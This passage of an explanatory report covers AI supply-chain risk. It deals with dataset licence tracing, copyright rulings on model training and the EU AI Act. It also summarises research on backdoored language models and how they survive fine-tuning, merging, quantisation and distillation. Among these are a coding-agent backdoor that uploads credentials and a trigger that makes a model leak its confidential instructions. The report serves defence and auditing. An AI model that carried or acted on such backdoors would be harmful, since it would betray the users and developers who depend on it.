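Kim and colleagues built an AI agent, AutoCompliance, to trace the licences of a dataset's sources automatically. It opens the dataset's web page, finds the licence and a list of sources, and repeats this for each source until it finds no more. Sources can include translation software and language models as well as other datasets.

The system scores each source from 1 (riskiest) to 5 (safest) on 14 criteria, such as the right to modify the data and past legal disputes. To grade the whole dataset it takes the worst score for each criterion from anywhere in the tree of sources, and adds these up with a weight for each criterion:

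$$R_{\text{agg}} = \sum_c w_c \min_{d} R_c(d)$$

Here $R_c(d)$ is the score of source $d$ on criterion $c$, and $w_c$ is that criterion's weight. A dataset's score for the right to modify drops from 5 to 1 if a single source forbids modification. Some low scores also cap the final grade directly.

The team started with 3,612 datasets and had 17,429 items once it included all their sources. Going by their own licences, 2,852 datasets were suitable for commercial use, but only 605 of these (21%) still were after the team traced their sources.

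This is a large fall, but part of it comes from LG's view of the law. As the UltraFeedback example shows, LG gives raw web data and Common Crawl its lowest grade, so any dataset built on them fails automatically. A court that considered training on public web pages lawful would presumably accept many of these datasets. The 605 are best read as the datasets a very cautious lawyer would approve, and the other 2,247 as uncertain to varying degrees rather than proven violations.

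The agent also makes mistakes. In a test on 216 datasets, its list of sources had an 81% overlap with the list agreed by a panel of legal experts. Lawyers working alone managed 64%. When the agent misses a source, it also misses everything below that source, so the dataset looks safer than it is. Misreadings can have the opposite effect because a dataset takes the worst score found among its sources. If the agent misread one source in 50 as stricter than it is, a dataset with 20 sources would have a 33% chance of an undeserved bad score ($1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$). Kim and colleagues acknowledge that errors spread through the tree and that the system treats all its findings as equally certain. LG now has lawyers check the results but, according to LG AI Research's *About NEXUS*, still can't guarantee their accuracy.

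The agent found licence terms for only 8,072 of the 17,429 items. A manual review concluded that most of the missing terms were not on the web.

### Following the terms into applications

Neither audit shows what happens to a licence after someone trains a model on the data. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected details of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models from Hugging Face and used the models' tags to link them to their training data. They then searched GitHub for Python programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. They analysed the structure of the code to exclude programs that mentioned a model in a comment but never loaded it. This left 136,375 software projects.

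Models and applications rarely kept the restrictive licences of the datasets and models they were built on. Only 3.9% of the links from share-alike datasets led to a model with a share-alike licence, and 20.7% of the links from non-commercial datasets led to a model with non-commercial terms. Most of the others led to models with permissive licences. Of the applications built on models with AI-specific licences, which often restrict use, only 0.4% kept a licence of that type.

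A changed licence is not always a conflict. To find conflicts, the team treated each licence as a set of permissions, duties and prohibitions, and looked for a duty in the earlier licence that the later one ruled out. It found one in 35.5% of links between models and applications. The result depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licences are compatible, as the team showed by repeating the analysis with two existing sets:

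| Link | The 2025 audit's rules | EU Licensing Assistant's rules | Rules from an earlier academic study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The older rules barely cover AI-specific licences, many of which require an application to include the model's original terms. Applications that replaced such a licence with a permissive one account for 84.9% of the conflicts between models and applications. Without these cases, the conflict rate would be 5.3%. The headline rate therefore mostly measures whether application developers copy AI licence terms into their projects.

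Some of those developers may have done nothing wrong. A program can contain only the model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when somebody runs it. In that case the developer never distributes the model, and the wording of the licence determines whether its terms must appear in the program's files.

In other respects the audit probably finds too little. It takes Hugging Face's tags as correct, so it would count UltraFeedback as permissively licensed and not flag it. It can't trace models whose developers don't declare their training data, and *Don't Trust the Label* reports that 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare theirs. It also misses products that companies keep private, such as C.

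In that later study, Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 complete paths from a dataset through a model to an application, and 62.3% of them passed through at least one item with no declared licence. In 89.5% of the cases where a dataset without a licence led to a model with one, the dataset was among the most influential 10%. Clear information about the rights in popular datasets such as ImageNet-1K, The Pile and BookCorpus would therefore help many people downstream, if anyone can supply it.

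### Three legal questions

Suppose the company learns that 2% of the text in D came with a non-commercial licence. Its lawyer would have to separate three questions.

Training a model on a text involves copying it, which normally requires the author's permission, but copyright law has exceptions. US law allows "fair use", which courts judge case by case, considering factors such as whether the new use transforms the work and whether it harms the market for the original. The EU has no fair-use rule but allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, under certain conditions, including lawful access. Mahari and colleagues expect fair use to be a weaker defence for datasets made specially for training models. Training on a fine-tuning dataset uses it as its creator intended, whereas training on a novel puts it to a new purpose.

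A copyright licence is a permission with conditions attached, so a laboratory that didn't need permission can generally ignore the conditions, unless it also accepted them as a contract, for example by agreeing to a website's terms. If it did need permission, breaking a condition can make it liable for infringement. Jewitt and colleagues cite a Court of Milan ruling that a company which broke the terms of an open-source software licence lost the licence retroactively, so its sales became copyright infringement.

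*Does the condition apply to the weights?* Even if the laboratory broke the law when it copied D, B may carry no obligation. That depends on whether B contains a copy of the text or counts as an adaptation of it. Most dataset licences don't address this. They were written for software or creative works, and it is unclear whether terms like "derivative work" include a trained model. This is the most important of the three questions for the company, because it never copied D and has only the weights.

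### Rulings from Munich, London and California

The best-known recent rulings are about works that AI developers used without any licence. They bear on whether developers need permission and on the status of the weights, but they leave open whether a developer who trains on a dataset must obey the conditions of its licence.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the developer of the Claude models in a US federal court in California. Judge William Alsup held in 2025 that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, according to Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed against the settlement. As Silicon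 Canals points out, other courts don't have to follow Alsup's fair-use ruling.

Because the law distinguishes training from piracy, two laboratories could train on identical text and face very different claims if one bought the books and the other took them from a pirate site. Nobody could tell from the dataset how each laboratory got the books, and a licence label might even mislead. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated with an MIT label until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023.

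US judges don't all agree about fair use either. In *Permissive-Washing*, Jewitt and colleagues contrast two other decisions from 2025. Meta won in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* a court rejected the fair-use defence of Ross, a start-up that had used a legal publisher's material to build a competing research tool. The cost of defending itself had forced Ross to close years before the ruling.

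The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November 2025 that a model's weights were, in the legal sense, a reproduction of song lyrics used to train it, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. GEMA, which represents composers and songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and ChatGPT would reproduce them in response to simple questions such as what the refrain of a certain song was. The lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence, and the court concluded that they were fixed in the weights. OpenAI objected that GEMA couldn't point to any particular data in the model that represented a song, but the court did not consider this necessary.

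The court also held that the text and data mining exception didn't cover memorised lyrics. The judges saw no need to consult the EU's Court of Justice, but they mentioned a Hungarian case then pending there, C-250/25. The European Audiovisual Observatory expected that case to clarify the same points for the whole EU. OpenAI's case has since moved to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists it as pending there.

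A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. Getty Images, a picture agency, had claimed that Stability infringed its copyright by copying its photographs for training, but dropped this claim near the end of the trial. As Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains, Stability didn't deny copying the pictures, but its witnesses testified fairly convincingly that all the training took place on servers outside the UK, where British copyright law doesn't apply. The High Court therefore never decided whether training in the UK requires permission.

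Getty still argued that offering the model to British users amounted to importing an infringing copy. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a model could be an "article" under the relevant law even though it is intangible, and that training on Getty's pictures had altered the weights. But she found that the weights held learned patterns, not the pictures, and that the model does not "store or reproduce any Copyright Works". Tobitt (2025) reported in the trade magazine Press Gazette that she later allowed Getty to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". In 2026, the law firm Pinsent Masons wrote in *Why Getty’s appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case.

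These two rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA proved that the model could reproduce nine song lyrics, while the London judge was deciding whether the whole model was a copy of the pictures used to train it. A large model may memorise a few texts word for word and retain only general patterns from the rest. The courts did differ on whether the form of storage mattered. The Munich court considered it enough that people could extract the lyrics, whatever form they took inside the model, whereas the London judge looked at what the weights held and found no pictures.

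If both decisions stand, the company's position depends on where it operates and what B can reproduce. In Germany, the owner of a non-commercial text in D would have a promising claim if B reproduced that text on request. The claim would be much weaker if the text had left only a faint statistical trace. In Britain, the weights would probably not be an infringing copy, although the output might be. In the United States, the laboratory could argue that it never needed the licence, provided it had obtained D lawfully.

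### What the EU requires developers to publish

Article 53 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Two of its duties concern training data.

Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including identifying and respecting opt-outs. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, rights holders can opt their works out of most text and data mining, for example through machine-readable instructions on a website, and a commercial developer then needs their permission. The Act's introductory text says this duty should apply to every provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever the training took place. This is meant to prevent developers from avoiding the rules by training elsewhere. Getty's main claim in Britain failed because the training took place abroad. Introductory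 text isn't binding in the way an article is, so a provider might dispute that the duty covers training outside the EU.

Providers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template from the EU's AI Office. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but not from these two.

The summary will identify some datasets by name. The Act's introduction says the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, for example by listing the main data collections and describing other sources in general terms. The template follows this approach, so the summary should name large public datasets and the websites that contributed the most scraped data, but can describe smaller datasets generally. If D made up much of B's training data, the laboratory's summary should name it. A small fine-tuning dataset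 might not be named, even if its licence is strict.

The Act doesn't require the summary to give the licence of each dataset it names, list the individual works in the dataset or identify the sources used to build it. A summary that named UltraFeedback would not mention Common Crawl unless the provider had also used it directly. The research group that publishes D has no duty under Article 53 unless it also provides a model. A summary would still help the company, which would usually have to guess whether the laboratory used D.

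### One file, several answers

An engineer can find out whether a server has a vulnerable version of PyTorch without asking what the company sells or which country it operates in. A backdoor in B doesn't depend on who the user is either, since the trigger works on any copy of the file, though some users have more to lose than others.

A licence obligation has no such general answer. Nobody attacked D, and C works as well as before. A university that uses B for research may be in full compliance while the company is not, and the company may be liable in Munich but not in London. If the Higher Regional Court overturns the GEMA ruling, B's legal status in Germany will change on the day of the judgment without any change to the file or its hash.

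The remedies also differ. The company could stop using C or buy a commercial licence from the owner of the text. The licence would solve the problem for this company without changing any weights, but it would not help anyone else who had built a product on B.

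## How the three risks pass to derived models

The company's C is probably not the only model built on B, so anyone who finds a problem in B will want to know which models derived from it have the problem too. Developers derive one model from another in four main ways: fine-tuning, merging, quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) and distillation (training on another model's outputs). According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models account for 21% of model downloads on Hugging Face and quantised ones for 4%. About 7% of downloads are of models at least two steps removed from the original.

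### Fine-tuning

The company starts with B's weights and adjusts them, so C begins with any backdoor that B has. Whether the backdoor survives depends on how the company's data pulls on it. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the model's error at producing the attacker's output when the trigger is present (a low value means a strong backdoor), and $L_{\text{clean}}$ its error on the company's data. One small training step on clean data changes the backdoor error by roughly

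$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{bd}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{clean}}$$

Training on clean data strengthens a backdoor when the adjustments that reduce the error on that data also reduce the error on the backdoor task, which makes the product of the two gradients positive. When the adjustments conflict, the training gradually removes the backdoor.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, a study of coding agents, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a backdoor that uploads a file of credentials to the attacker when a certain comment appears in the code. The attack worked every time at first. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean coding sessions, as an honest developer might, and the attack's success rate on triggered prompts fell to 8% in the model with 3 billion weights, 20% in the 7-billion model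 and 7% in the 30-billion model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for solving tasks, changed none of these figures by more than one percentage point.

An attacker can prepare for this by training the backdoored model further before handing it over. Zhan and colleagues did this to strengthen the backdoor and make it more compatible with ordinary coding work. Without seeing the developer's data, they raised the final success rate to 76% in the 7-billion-weight model and 36% in the largest.

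A 20% success rate means that the model has the backdoor and that it works about one time in five when triggered. If attempts were independent, an agent that met the trigger ten times would have an 89% chance of uploading the file at least once. But inserting the backdoor had cut the largest model's score on a standard coding test from 33.7% to 6.7%, which a developer would probably notice.

How an attacker makes a backdoor can matter more to its survival than the developer's later fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors in small models by fine-tuning each model twice, first on clean examples of the task the attacker had targeted and then on mathematics and programming. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the success rate of a backdoor with a fixed, rare trigger fell from 46% to zero. The rate for a backdoor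 made by editing the weights directly went from 53% to 52%, and the rate for one with a trigger optimised to agree with clean training stayed at 100%.

That 100% success rate depended on mixing some of the earlier clean data into the second round, a common precaution against forgetting. Without that data, the rate fell to 67%. Methods that preserve a model's useful skills can therefore also preserve its backdoor.

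A derived model can inherit a backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy on its ordinary task. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and the backdoor makes the model reveal its confidential instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean original.

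Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes an attack on image models that is designed to work this way, but fine-tuning can activate a backdoor even when the attacker didn't plan for it. Hu and colleagues poisoned agents during initial training, and these agents seldom ran the attacker's command until clean fine-tuning had taught them the format of a conversation. Safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors either.

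### Merging

Merging combines the weights of several models into one, without using the original training data. Developers first averaged snapshots from a single training run, as *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) recounts, and later merged models fine-tuned for different tasks to get one that could do them all. The simplest method is a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{backdoored}}$$

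The attacker supplies one of the models but doesn't choose $\alpha$. *BadJudge* (2025) cites a finding that the clean model dilutes the backdoor when $\alpha$ is small, for example 0.5. However, *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) warns that a merged model may inherit a working backdoor, and that the weights responsible are hard to separate from those the model needs for its normal tasks.

The merging method also affects how well a backdoor survives fine-tuning. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) tests a backdoor that becomes active when a developer merges the model with another. Fine-tuning the merged model generally made the attack much weaker, but the attack remained highly effective when the models were merged with TIES. TIES keeps only the largest changes from each parent and resolves conflicts between those changes before combining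 them, which may protect a backdoor from dilution. Fine-tuning the attacker's model before the merge could backfire, because it activated the backdoor early and the merge then passed it on.

### Quantisation

Quantisation rounds every weight in a model to a value that a smaller format can represent. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16, for example, cuts the model's size by three quarters. Quantisation usually involves no new training, so there is little reason to expect it to remove a backdoor.

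*Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports that backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time at every precision tested, and as often at eight bits as at full precision. Only one of five defences found the backdoors at full precision, and it failed on the eight-bit copies. A volunteer's compressed copy of B could therefore be as dangerous as the file it came from and harder to inspect.

*TrojanMaxxing* (2026), which covers backdoors edited into models that process images, reports more mixed results. In one text-reading model, the backdoor still worked 96% of the time when the model was quantised to four bits. At eight bits the backdoor stopped working, but so did much of the model, whose agreement with the unedited version on ordinary inputs was only 0.39. Unedited models worked at both precisions, so the editing had apparently made the weights fragile. Quantisation never removed a backdoor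 without also leaving the model unusable.

An attacker can also use quantisation as the trigger for a backdoor. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) studies models that turn malicious when compressed. An attack designed for one compression method often failed under another. For the same change of method, one translation model scored 0.552 for transfer and another only 0.063. All the models had about a billion weights. Even at full precision, the attack lowered the general language models' scores on a knowledge test by 4 to 7 percentage points. A strict tester might notice that drop, but passing a test for malicious behaviour at full precision wouldn't show that a four-bit copy is safe.

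### Distillation

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a "teacher" model and trains a "student", usually a smaller model, on the answers. The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights. If the developer can see the probability $p_T(t)$ that the teacher gives to each possible next token $t$, the student can learn to match all of these probabilities, not just the words of the answer. Training then reduces the gap

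$$\sum_t p_T(t) \log \frac{p_T(t)}{p_S(t)}$$

where $p_S(t)$ is the student's probability for the same token.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six backdoored versions of Meta's Llama 2 into student models using a popular public set of instructions. With the trigger present, the teachers complied with between 10% and 93% of harmful requests. The students complied with fewer than 6%, and in half the cases the trigger made no difference. The trigger strings hardly ever appeared in the instructions, so the students had almost no chance to learn the triggers' effect.

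The researchers then built triggers from several common words that rarely appear together. Suppose one of these words raises the probability that the teacher starts to comply with a harmful request from 1% to 3%. The teacher still refuses, and a person reading its answer would see nothing wrong, but the student learns from the increased probability. After many such examples, the full trigger worked on students up to about 60% of the time.

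For comparison, students of a clean teacher also complied with 10% to 20% of harmful requests. The attacker also had to guess which public dataset the developer would use, although the attack sometimes worked even when the guess was wrong. A teacher's answers alone can pass on a hidden tendency when the student starts as a copy of the teacher. Clarke and colleagues used a form of distillation when their lists of numbers taught one model to answer in German like another.

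### Containing a component and descending from one

If the company's product includes PyTorch 2.5.1, it contains the faulty loader unchanged, and a scanner can confirm this from the version number or the code. But C may contain no intact piece of B, because fine-tuning can change every weight. A search for B's bytes in C could then find nothing even if the backdoor still worked.

A model derived from an affected parent may therefore inherit the defect, but it is not certain to. Judging by the experiments, a backdoor seems likely to survive quantisation and unlikely to survive distillation if it uses an ordinary rare trigger. But researchers made all of these backdoors themselves, and nobody knows what share of derived models in actual use would inherit an attacker's backdoor.

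Licence obligations depend on legal rules, which needn't match the technical facts. If the laboratory signs a contract to use a text only in non-commercial models, it has to keep that promise even if the text has no measurable effect on B. If the copyright in a very influential text expires, or its owner sells the laboratory a broader licence, the old condition lapses even though the weights stay the same.

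A developer can also resolve many licence conflicts by changing the model's licence, which Jewitt and colleagues estimated would work for 78% of the conflicts they found between datasets and models. In 14.2% of conflicts, no licence could satisfy all the inherited terms, so a downstream developer would have to choose a different model.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

To trace B's descendants, an investigator needs a record of which models came from which. Hugging Face lets developers tag a model with its parent's name and the operation they used to derive it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these tags to arrange 1.86 million models into family trees. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, and some models in the collection were nearly 40 generations deep.

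The researchers compared licences in 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. In 14.98% of pairs, or about 48,000, the child had a different licence. Most changes were from commercial or restrictive licences to permissive or share-alike ones. For example, the licence of Google's Gemma models requires anyone who distributes a derived model to pass on its terms, but the most common changes were to Apache 2.0 and MIT, which don't include those terms.

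Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. They didn't assess whether individual changes broke the parent model's licence terms. They also found that a derived model's description was about half as long as its parent's on average, and that about 30% of derived models had descriptions that mentioned automatic generation.

It is unclear how many parent links are missing from the record. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models name a parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the share with no documented parentage at over 60%, and notes that the field for naming a parent is optional and unverified. Some of the models that name no parent are originals, so neither figure measures the missing links directly. Sources disagree on how many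 models have a description page. Laufer and colleagues found one for 67% of models, while Horwitz and colleagues report that more than half have none.

Links to training data are even scarcer, according to Jewitt and colleagues. Researchers also sometimes remove links to parent models. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps only the most downloaded parent of each merged model, to avoid counting the model several times. This is sensible for statistics, but a security search on the same graph would miss a merged model whose less popular parent had the backdoor.

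Comparing weights can recover some missing links between a model and its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads a small sample of a model's weights and compares it with samples from known base models. It identified the right parent in 13 of 13 cases and gave no false positives in 107 comparisons with wrong ones. With so few cases, the true success rate could be as low as 79% (a 95% confidence bound). The tool can also separate many merged models into their parents, because averaging two models' weights averages their samples in the same proportions.

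Similarity alone doesn't show which of two models came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses this by comparing both with a third member of the family. If the weights are unavailable, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the finding that a child model inherits its parent's fit to the examples the parent trained on. It measures the probability each model assigns to those examples and builds a tree from the results. The method was tested on 25 trees, which cover only a small part of Hugging Face.

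### "Affected" as a search

Horwitz and colleagues propose a graph with a point for every model and an arrow for every operation that turned one model into another. If the graph also includes datasets, an investigator can start at an item with a confirmed problem, follow the arrows forward and give each item a status:

- Affected: somebody has reproduced the problem in this item, or its hash matches that of an affected file.
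- Possibly affected: a known path leads here from an affected item, but nobody has established whether the problem came with it.
- Not affected: the full lineage contains no affected item, or specific evidence shows that the problem didn't pass on.
- Unknown: a gap in the lineage hides whether such a path exists.

For licences, the evidence is legal, and the status has to refer to a particular use in a particular country. CVE's single "unknown" status would cover both possibly affected models, which need a test or a legal opinion, and unknown models, for which someone has to find a missing fact about their origin.

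Testing can show fairly reliably that a known trigger doesn't work on a model. If the trigger fails on all 300 suitable prompts tested, its true success rate is probably below 1%. An ordinary scan for unknown triggers is much weaker evidence and shouldn't be enough to mark a model "not affected".

Gaps in the record compound with each generation of derived models. If developers had documented 70% of the links between models and their parents, a search that followed one parent per model would find 70% of an affected model's children but only about 34% of its great-grandchildren ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$). A short list of affected models may therefore reflect poor records.

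### The invented case with a fourth model

Suppose the company downloaded the altered copy of B, fine-tuned it to make C, and then distilled C into a small model, E, for customers' phones. The path runs from D to B, to the altered copy, to C, and to E. Investigators know the altered copy's trigger.

They also found poisoned text in D. The research group removed it on 1 March, but the laboratory hasn't said when it downloaded D. Some of the text in D came with a non-commercial condition. The commercial licence that the company bought from that text's owner covers C but not E. The licence column below applies to commercial use in a country where the courts haven't settled whether such conditions extend to a model's weights.

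| Item | Weight tampering | Data poisoning at source | Licence obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset D | Not affected | Affected in copies from before 1 March | Affected |
| B, the laboratory's original | Not affected | Unknown | Possibly affected |
| B, the altered copy | Affected | Unknown | Possibly affected |
| Model C | Possibly affected | Unknown | Not affected |
| Model E | Possibly affected | Unknown | Possibly affected |

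The company can find out whether the tampering affects C by testing the trigger on it. If the trigger works on 20 of 100 prompts, the company can list C as affected. E would still need its own test, because distillation often fails to pass on a rare trigger.

Knowing when the laboratory downloaded D would change the poisoning entry for all four models. If it downloaded D after 1 March, all four are free of this poison. If it downloaded D earlier, all four are possibly affected and need testing.

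The licence column follows a different pattern. C is clear because the company paid, although the text influenced C as much as before. E is uncertain again because the new licence doesn't mention E. A licence condition can apply to a model even when its parent is clear, whereas a backdoor that fine-tuning had removed from C couldn't reach E through C.

If a different company had made E and not named its teacher, an outside investigator would have to mark E "unknown" for all three risks. Comparing weights wouldn't reveal the link to C, because distillation doesn't copy weights.

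## What existing AI risk catalogues list

Public lists other than CVE might mention the altered copy of B or the poisoned text in D. Other organisations publish catalogues of AI risks, and several of these name tampering and poisoning. But they list different kinds of thing, and the company could not learn anything about a particular file from most of them.

MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, a history of CWE, distinguishes attacks, vulnerabilities and weaknesses, which people often confuse. An attack is what an adversary does, and MITRE lists patterns of attack in CAPEC. A vulnerability is an exploitable condition in a particular product, and MITRE lists these in CVE. A weakness is the underlying condition that makes the vulnerability possible, and MITRE lists these in CWE.

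The lookalike of B shows the difference between an attack, a vulnerability and a weakness. The attack is to fine-tune a model so that it has a backdoor and publish it under a misleading name. The vulnerability is the backdoor in one specific file, identified by its hash. The weakness is arguably in the company's own process, since the company downloaded a model without checking who had published it. If the backdoor later reveals a customer's letters, that is an incident, a fourth kind of entry a catalogue can list.

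A catalogue of attacks or weaknesses helps a developer decide what to guard against. To learn that its copy of B is bad, the company would need a catalogue of individual cases, with entries precise enough for software to match them to a file.

### Attacks and techniques

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that gives each type of attack a definition and an identifier. It lists data poisoning, which targets training examples, separately from model poisoning, which targets the model itself. NIST's definition of data poisoning is broader than data poisoning at source because it also covers attackers with access to the developer's own copy of the data.

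These identifiers look a little like CVE numbers, but each covers a type of attack rather than a particular vulnerability. The one for model poisoning would apply equally to PoisonGPT, AISLE's coding models and the lookalike of B. The taxonomy does not cover licence obligations, since they involve no attack.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews public sources that could help defenders recognise attacks on AI. It compares ATLAS to ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The team, from the telecoms company Orange, considers ATLAS more suitable for day-to-day security work than general guidelines, because analysts can combine it with the threat data feeds they already use.

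ATLAS lists techniques for poisoning training data, manipulating models and compromising the AI supply chain. It also has case studies, including PoisonGPT, that show how an attacker combined several techniques. Another case study concerns VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for security companies to examine. In 2020 somebody uploaded many slightly altered versions of one ransomware program, and several companies' tools began to classify the files as that ransomware, although most of them would not run. This is a rare example of data poisoning at source outside a laboratory, though the affected models were malware detectors, not language models.

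The case studies are written accounts for analysts. They are useful for planning a defence, but a scanner could not match them against an inventory.

Attack counts based on these catalogues should be treated with care. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks from a dataset based on ATLAS, which found that 35.2% targeted data. They also cite a study that found 89 real-world attack scenarios in ATLAS and the AI Incident Database combined. The first analysis therefore includes 176 attacks on data alone, about twice the second study's total for all kinds of attack. The two must be counting different things, and neither total is a good estimate of how often attackers poison data in practice.

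### The AI entries in CWE

CWE influences CVE more than the other catalogues of types do, because CVE records cite CWE entries as the cause of a flaw. A CNA that wanted to issue a record for the hijacked copy of B would have to look for a suitable CWE entry.

Version 4.20 of MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), released on 30 April 2026, made the AI entries easier to find by grouping them in a view, which is a selection of entries on one subject. The view, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then on the list (1.8%). All 17 were existing entries, as version 4.20 added no new weaknesses.

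Thirteen of the 17 are general software weaknesses that often occur in AI products. MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* includes CWE-502 and CWE-94, the two weakness types GitHub assigned to the 2026 PyTorch loading flaw. CWE therefore covers attacks on the loader well.

The remaining four make up a category of their own, MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*. None of them is about poisoned data or altered weights, although two come close enough that a CNA might be tempted to use them for a backdoor:

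| Entry | What is wrong with the product | Would it fit a backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | It doesn't properly handle altered inputs that make an automated recogniser see the wrong thing | Partly, since a trigger is such an input |
| CWE-1426 | It doesn't sufficiently check a generative model's output against its own security, content or privacy policy | Only as a flaw in the application that uses the model |
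| CWE-1427 | It builds prompts in a way that stops the model from telling users' text apart from the developer's instructions | No |
| CWE-1434 | It runs a model with settings that cause too many errors | No, since the settings are separate from the weights |

The street-sign detector in the BadNets experiment fits the wording of CWE-1039 quite well, since a sticker made it misread the sign. But researchers can also fool an untampered detector by designing a sticker that exploits its ordinary mistakes. CWE-1039 would describe both cases the same way, so a reader of the record could not tell whether a model had a backdoor. The remedies also differ, since a clean copy of the weights would fix only the tampered detector.

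If C gave a customer a harmful answer because of a backdoor, CWE-1426 would instead apply to the company's failure to check C's output. That criticism may be fair, but the resulting record would be about the company's product, so nobody else who had downloaded the lookalike of B would learn anything from it. NVIDIA recommends much the same division of blame.

CWE mentions training data and weights as part of the defence against prompt injection. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a European vulnerability database's copy of the prompt-injection entry, recommends that developers include training examples that teach a model to ignore malicious inputs, and that they repeat their security tests whenever they change models or update the weights. Repeating the tests could help the company catch some problems in B, but the tests are for prompt injection, and a tester would still have to guess a backdoor's trigger.

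MITRE prohibits CNAs from citing a CWE category or view as the cause of a flaw, since both only group entries. A record for a backdoor would need a specific weakness, and a CNA that can't find one is likely to choose by the harm instead. Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, says in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026) that newcomers find it hard to distinguish a vulnerability from its underlying weakness, and that they sometimes choose an entry by the outcome of an attack. A backdoor that leaked letters might be filed under exposure of sensitive information, along with thousands of web applications that leak data for unrelated reasons.

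### Why CWE has no entry for poisoning

MITRE acknowledges in a research note in its AI view that, as of version 4.20, common attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them, and that much of the latest research has concentrated on the attacks.

Data poisoning, for example, is difficult to turn into a CWE entry because the name describes what the attacker does, and the entry has to describe what the victim did wrong. When an attacker buys an expired domain that hosted some of a dataset's images, the mistake is easy to identify. The developer didn't check the downloaded images against the published hashes. CWE-345, a general entry for accepting data without properly verifying its origin or authenticity, would cover this.

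An edit to Wikipedia just before a snapshot is harder to describe as a weakness, because the snapshot is authentic and its hash is correct. The developer's only mistake was to train on text that strangers can edit. Nearly every developer of a large language model does this, so an entry for it would not be very informative.

Weight tampering also has near matches outside the AI view. CWE-1357 covers products built from components that aren't trustworthy enough, which describes the company's decision to use the lookalike. CWE-506 covers products that contain malicious code, but it fits only if weights count as code, which CVE's rules leave open. The gap in CWE is therefore smaller than the AI view alone suggests, but CWE still lacks an entry that would let an analyst search for every known case of altered weights.

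According to the research note, AI researchers tend to treat code and data as very different, but MITRE considers the difference less important for CWE because most entries describe insecure behaviour, which can result from a design, a coding mistake, a bad setting or what a model learned from data. By that reasoning, CWE could include a weakness that exists only in a model's weights.

A shortage of examples makes these risks harder to catalogue. CWE grew out of MITRE's PLOVER project, which sorted more than 1,500 real CVE records into roughly 290 types of flaw, or about five per type. Public cases of tampered weights are rare, and most are demonstrations, which CVE's rules exclude. CVE records are a natural source of examples for new CWE types, and CNAs find it easier to write records when a suitable type exists, so a risk with no CVE records and no CWE type may stay off both lists for a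 long time.

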